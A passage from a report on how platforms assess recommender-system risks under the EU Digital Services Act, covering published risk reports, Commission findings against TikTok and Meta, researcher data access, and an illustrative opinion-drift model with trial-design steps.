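Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Article 34 doesn't define "critical". A platform that wants to change its ranking weights therefore needs a rough forecast to decide whether it must do a full assessment.

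Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as testing and adapting recommender systems. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. That version could serve as a baseline, but only if the platform assigns users to it at random.

The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work together, notes that platforms must publish their pre-launch assessments as well as their annual ones. It also quotes recital 90 of the Act, which says that assessments should use the best available scientific insights and platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected. But the report doesn't identify any good or best practices, so it doesn't give platforms a recommended way to forecast.

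### What platforms have published

There is no public sign that any platform has used a model of preference change in these assessments. The evidence comes mostly from outside reviews of long documents, so the reviewers could have missed an isolated example.

The civil society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025, focusing on risks to elections and civic discourse. Their review, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), found no baseline metrics, measurable outcomes or counterfactual analysis. Without these, nobody outside the companies can check whether a change to a feed raised or lowered these risks.

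TikTok's 2025 report comes closest to discussing feedback loops. In it, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly watching similar videos can harm users even if each video is within the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). But TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also includes long sessions and social comparison. It rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely, and says its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

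The main safeguard is meant to avoid showing many similar videos in a row. But TikTok supports its lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules. As Isola points out, the safeguard deals with videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. The report also has little information on what users see after a first video on a harmful theme.

The 2026 reports focus on other topics, mainly child safety and generative AI, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), though some reports had not been published by 1 December.

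Independent auditors also check compliance every year. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* reports that the auditors' negative opinions in 2024/2025 were most common for content moderation duties, such as handling complaints. Regulators most often requested information about risk assessment, followed by recommender systems.

Companies may have better evidence than they publish. KGI's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), which compares EU assessments by Snap and YouTube with documents from US lawsuits, reports that the companies study user behaviour internally and weigh safety against engagement and growth. Some platforms may therefore make forecasts that they leave out of their public reports.

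### What the Commission has found

In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or adequately reduced the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which interacting with videos about sadness or body image leads to more of them.

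That loop can narrow a feed even if the user's tastes stay fixed. The Commission is concerned about how the repeated exposure affects mental health, so its reasoning depends on evidence about exposure and harm, not on a model of changing tastes.

The Commission also objects that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences and test the algorithm regularly. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms its findings, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

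In July 2026 the European Commission also made a preliminary finding against Meta, criticizing Meta's assessment of features such as infinite scroll and highly personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, Slaughter and May expects the Commission to want platform-specific evidence, including internal data on user behaviour.

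### Data access under Article 40

Some of the missing evidence may be available under Article 40, which lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks in the EU and check whether the platforms' countermeasures work. The detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

The available data include what individual users saw and the results of algorithm tests. The Commission's Victor Alamercery told a meeting in Paris in November 2026 that researchers could access neither before, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. Platforms produce these data themselves, so researchers need to check them against other sources, such as court documents.

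Article 40 gives access only to existing data, so it doesn't oblige a platform to run a new experiment. A platform can also ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would expose trade secrets. Logs don't record users' opinions, so to estimate a feed's effect on opinions, researchers would also have to survey users and link the answers to what those users saw.

### An illustrative forecast

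Suppose a platform plans a feed that shows people political content somewhat more extreme than their own views. The following forecast of its effect is an illustration with invented numbers.

A user's opinion x lies between −1 and 1 and starts at x₀ = 0.2. The new feed shows content at kx, with k = 1.5, so this user first sees content at 0.3. Each week, the opinion changes by

a(kx − x) + b(x₀ − x)

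The first term moves the opinion a fraction a of the way toward the content, and the second pulls it a fraction b of the way back to where it started. This is the Friedkin-Johnsen model with a feed in place of other people. Here a is 0.04, roughly the effect of four items a week that each move the opinion 1% of the way toward the content. That is slow enough to be compatible with the YouTube experiments.

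The pull-back b determines how quickly an effect fades. If the user returned to a feed that matched their opinion, half of any shift would disappear in about 7 weeks with b = 0.10, and in about 27 weeks with b = 0.025. The forecasts for the new feed are:

| Time on the new feed | b = 0.10 | b = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 7 weeks | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| 26 weeks | 0.244 | 0.298 |
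| 1 year | 0.249 | 0.384 |
| 2 years | 0.250 | 0.525 |
| Limit | 0.250 | 1.000 |

After seven weeks, the length of the X experiment, the two forecasts differ by less than 0.006. In the limit, they differ fourfold.

### Where the opinion settles

The opinion stops changing when the two terms cancel:

a(k − 1)x + b(x₀ − x) = 0

Solving for x gives the limit:

x = b·x₀ / (b − a(k − 1))

Each week, the distance from this point is multiplied by 1 − b + a(k − 1). The opinion therefore settles there only if b − a(k − 1) is between 0 and 2. With values this small, only the lower bound matters, so the condition is

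b > a(k − 1)

In the example, a(k − 1) is 0.02. The denominator is 0.08 when b is 0.10 and 0.005 when b is 0.025. Close to the threshold, a small change in b has a large effect on the limit.

The opinion can't reach the limit of 1.0, because the feed would then have to show content at 1.5, which is off the scale. With content capped at 1, the formula stops applying once the opinion passes 0.67, after more than three years. The opinion then settles at (a + b·x₀)/(a + b), or 0.69. This is still almost three times the limit with the stronger pull-back, and the two-year forecast of 0.525 doesn't change.

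| Pull-back b | 7 weeks | 2 years | Limit, content capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.226 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 0.227 | 0.459 | 0.60 |
| 0.025 | 0.228 | 0.525 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.228 | 0.616 | 0.73 |

### Why a short trial can't settle it

The opinion starts at x₀, so there is no pull-back in the first week, and the opinion changes by a(k − 1)x₀ = 0.004 whatever the value of b. The pull-back becomes noticeable only after the opinion has moved some distance, so a short trial mostly measures the push from the feed.

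A larger sample would help, but each group would need about 21,000 people, roughly four times as many as in the whole X experiment. That would give an 80% chance of telling the two seven-week forecasts apart at the 5% significance level, assuming that individual changes in measured opinion have a standard deviation of 0.2.

Even that calculation assumes that the platform knows a. A user with a = 0.0492 and b = 0.10 would also reach 0.228 after seven weeks, but would settle at 0.265. Even a perfect measurement of this user's opinion at seven weeks couldn't distinguish them from the one who would settle at 0.69.

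### Steps of a defensible forecast

1. Choose a baseline. With a feed that matches each user's opinion, the user in the example stays at 0.2, so with b = 0.025 the new feed's effect after two years is about 0.33. With a balanced feed whose content averages zero, the user would drift to 0.08, and the effect would be about 0.45.

2. Choose an outcome that can reveal the effect. Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, so the platform should measure how far people move in the direction they already leaned.

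3. Give a range for each parameter and check whether the stability condition holds throughout. With b = 0.025, reducing a to 0.02 lowers the limit to 0.33. Raising a to 0.06 breaks the condition, and only the cap on content then stops the opinion from growing.

4. Run rival models with the same data. If they disagree about the long run, the forecast should include the disagreement.

5. Before the trial, commit to a prediction that could fail. "Opinions may become more extreme" is too vague, since almost any result would fit it.

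### Measurements that would narrow this forecast

The platform could return a random half of the trial's users to the old feed after seven weeks and survey them again seven weeks later. If the old feed matches users' opinions, the models predict:

| Model | After 7 weeks on the new feed | After 7 more weeks on the old feed |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions never change | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| b = 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.211 |
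| b = 0.025 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| No pull-back | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| b = 0.10, but newly followed accounts keep the feed at k = 1.5 | 0.222 | 0.234 |

If b is between 0.025 and 0.10, 48% to 84% of the shift should remain. The fraction that remains doesn't depend on a, so it measures the pull-back directly. If opinions keep moving outward instead, the simple model has failed, and the platform should check whether users now follow different accounts.

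The platform would measure k from exposure logs. With b = 0.025, the stability condition fails once k exceeds 1.625. The platform should keep measuring k after launch, because a feed may behave differently in a small test than it does once it learns from all users.

Running the trial for longer would help most. At 26 weeks, the two original forecasts differ by 0.053, about ten times as much as at seven weeks. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, about 220 people per group would be enough to tell them apart, or about 880 if individual changes varied twice as much. The user with a = 0.0492 would be at 0.257 by then, clearly below the 0.298 forecast for the weaker pull-back. The platform could run this trial on a small random group before a full launch. But if the weaker pull-back were correct, the people in that group would have moved by about 0.1, and half of that shift would remain six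 months after they returned to the old feed.
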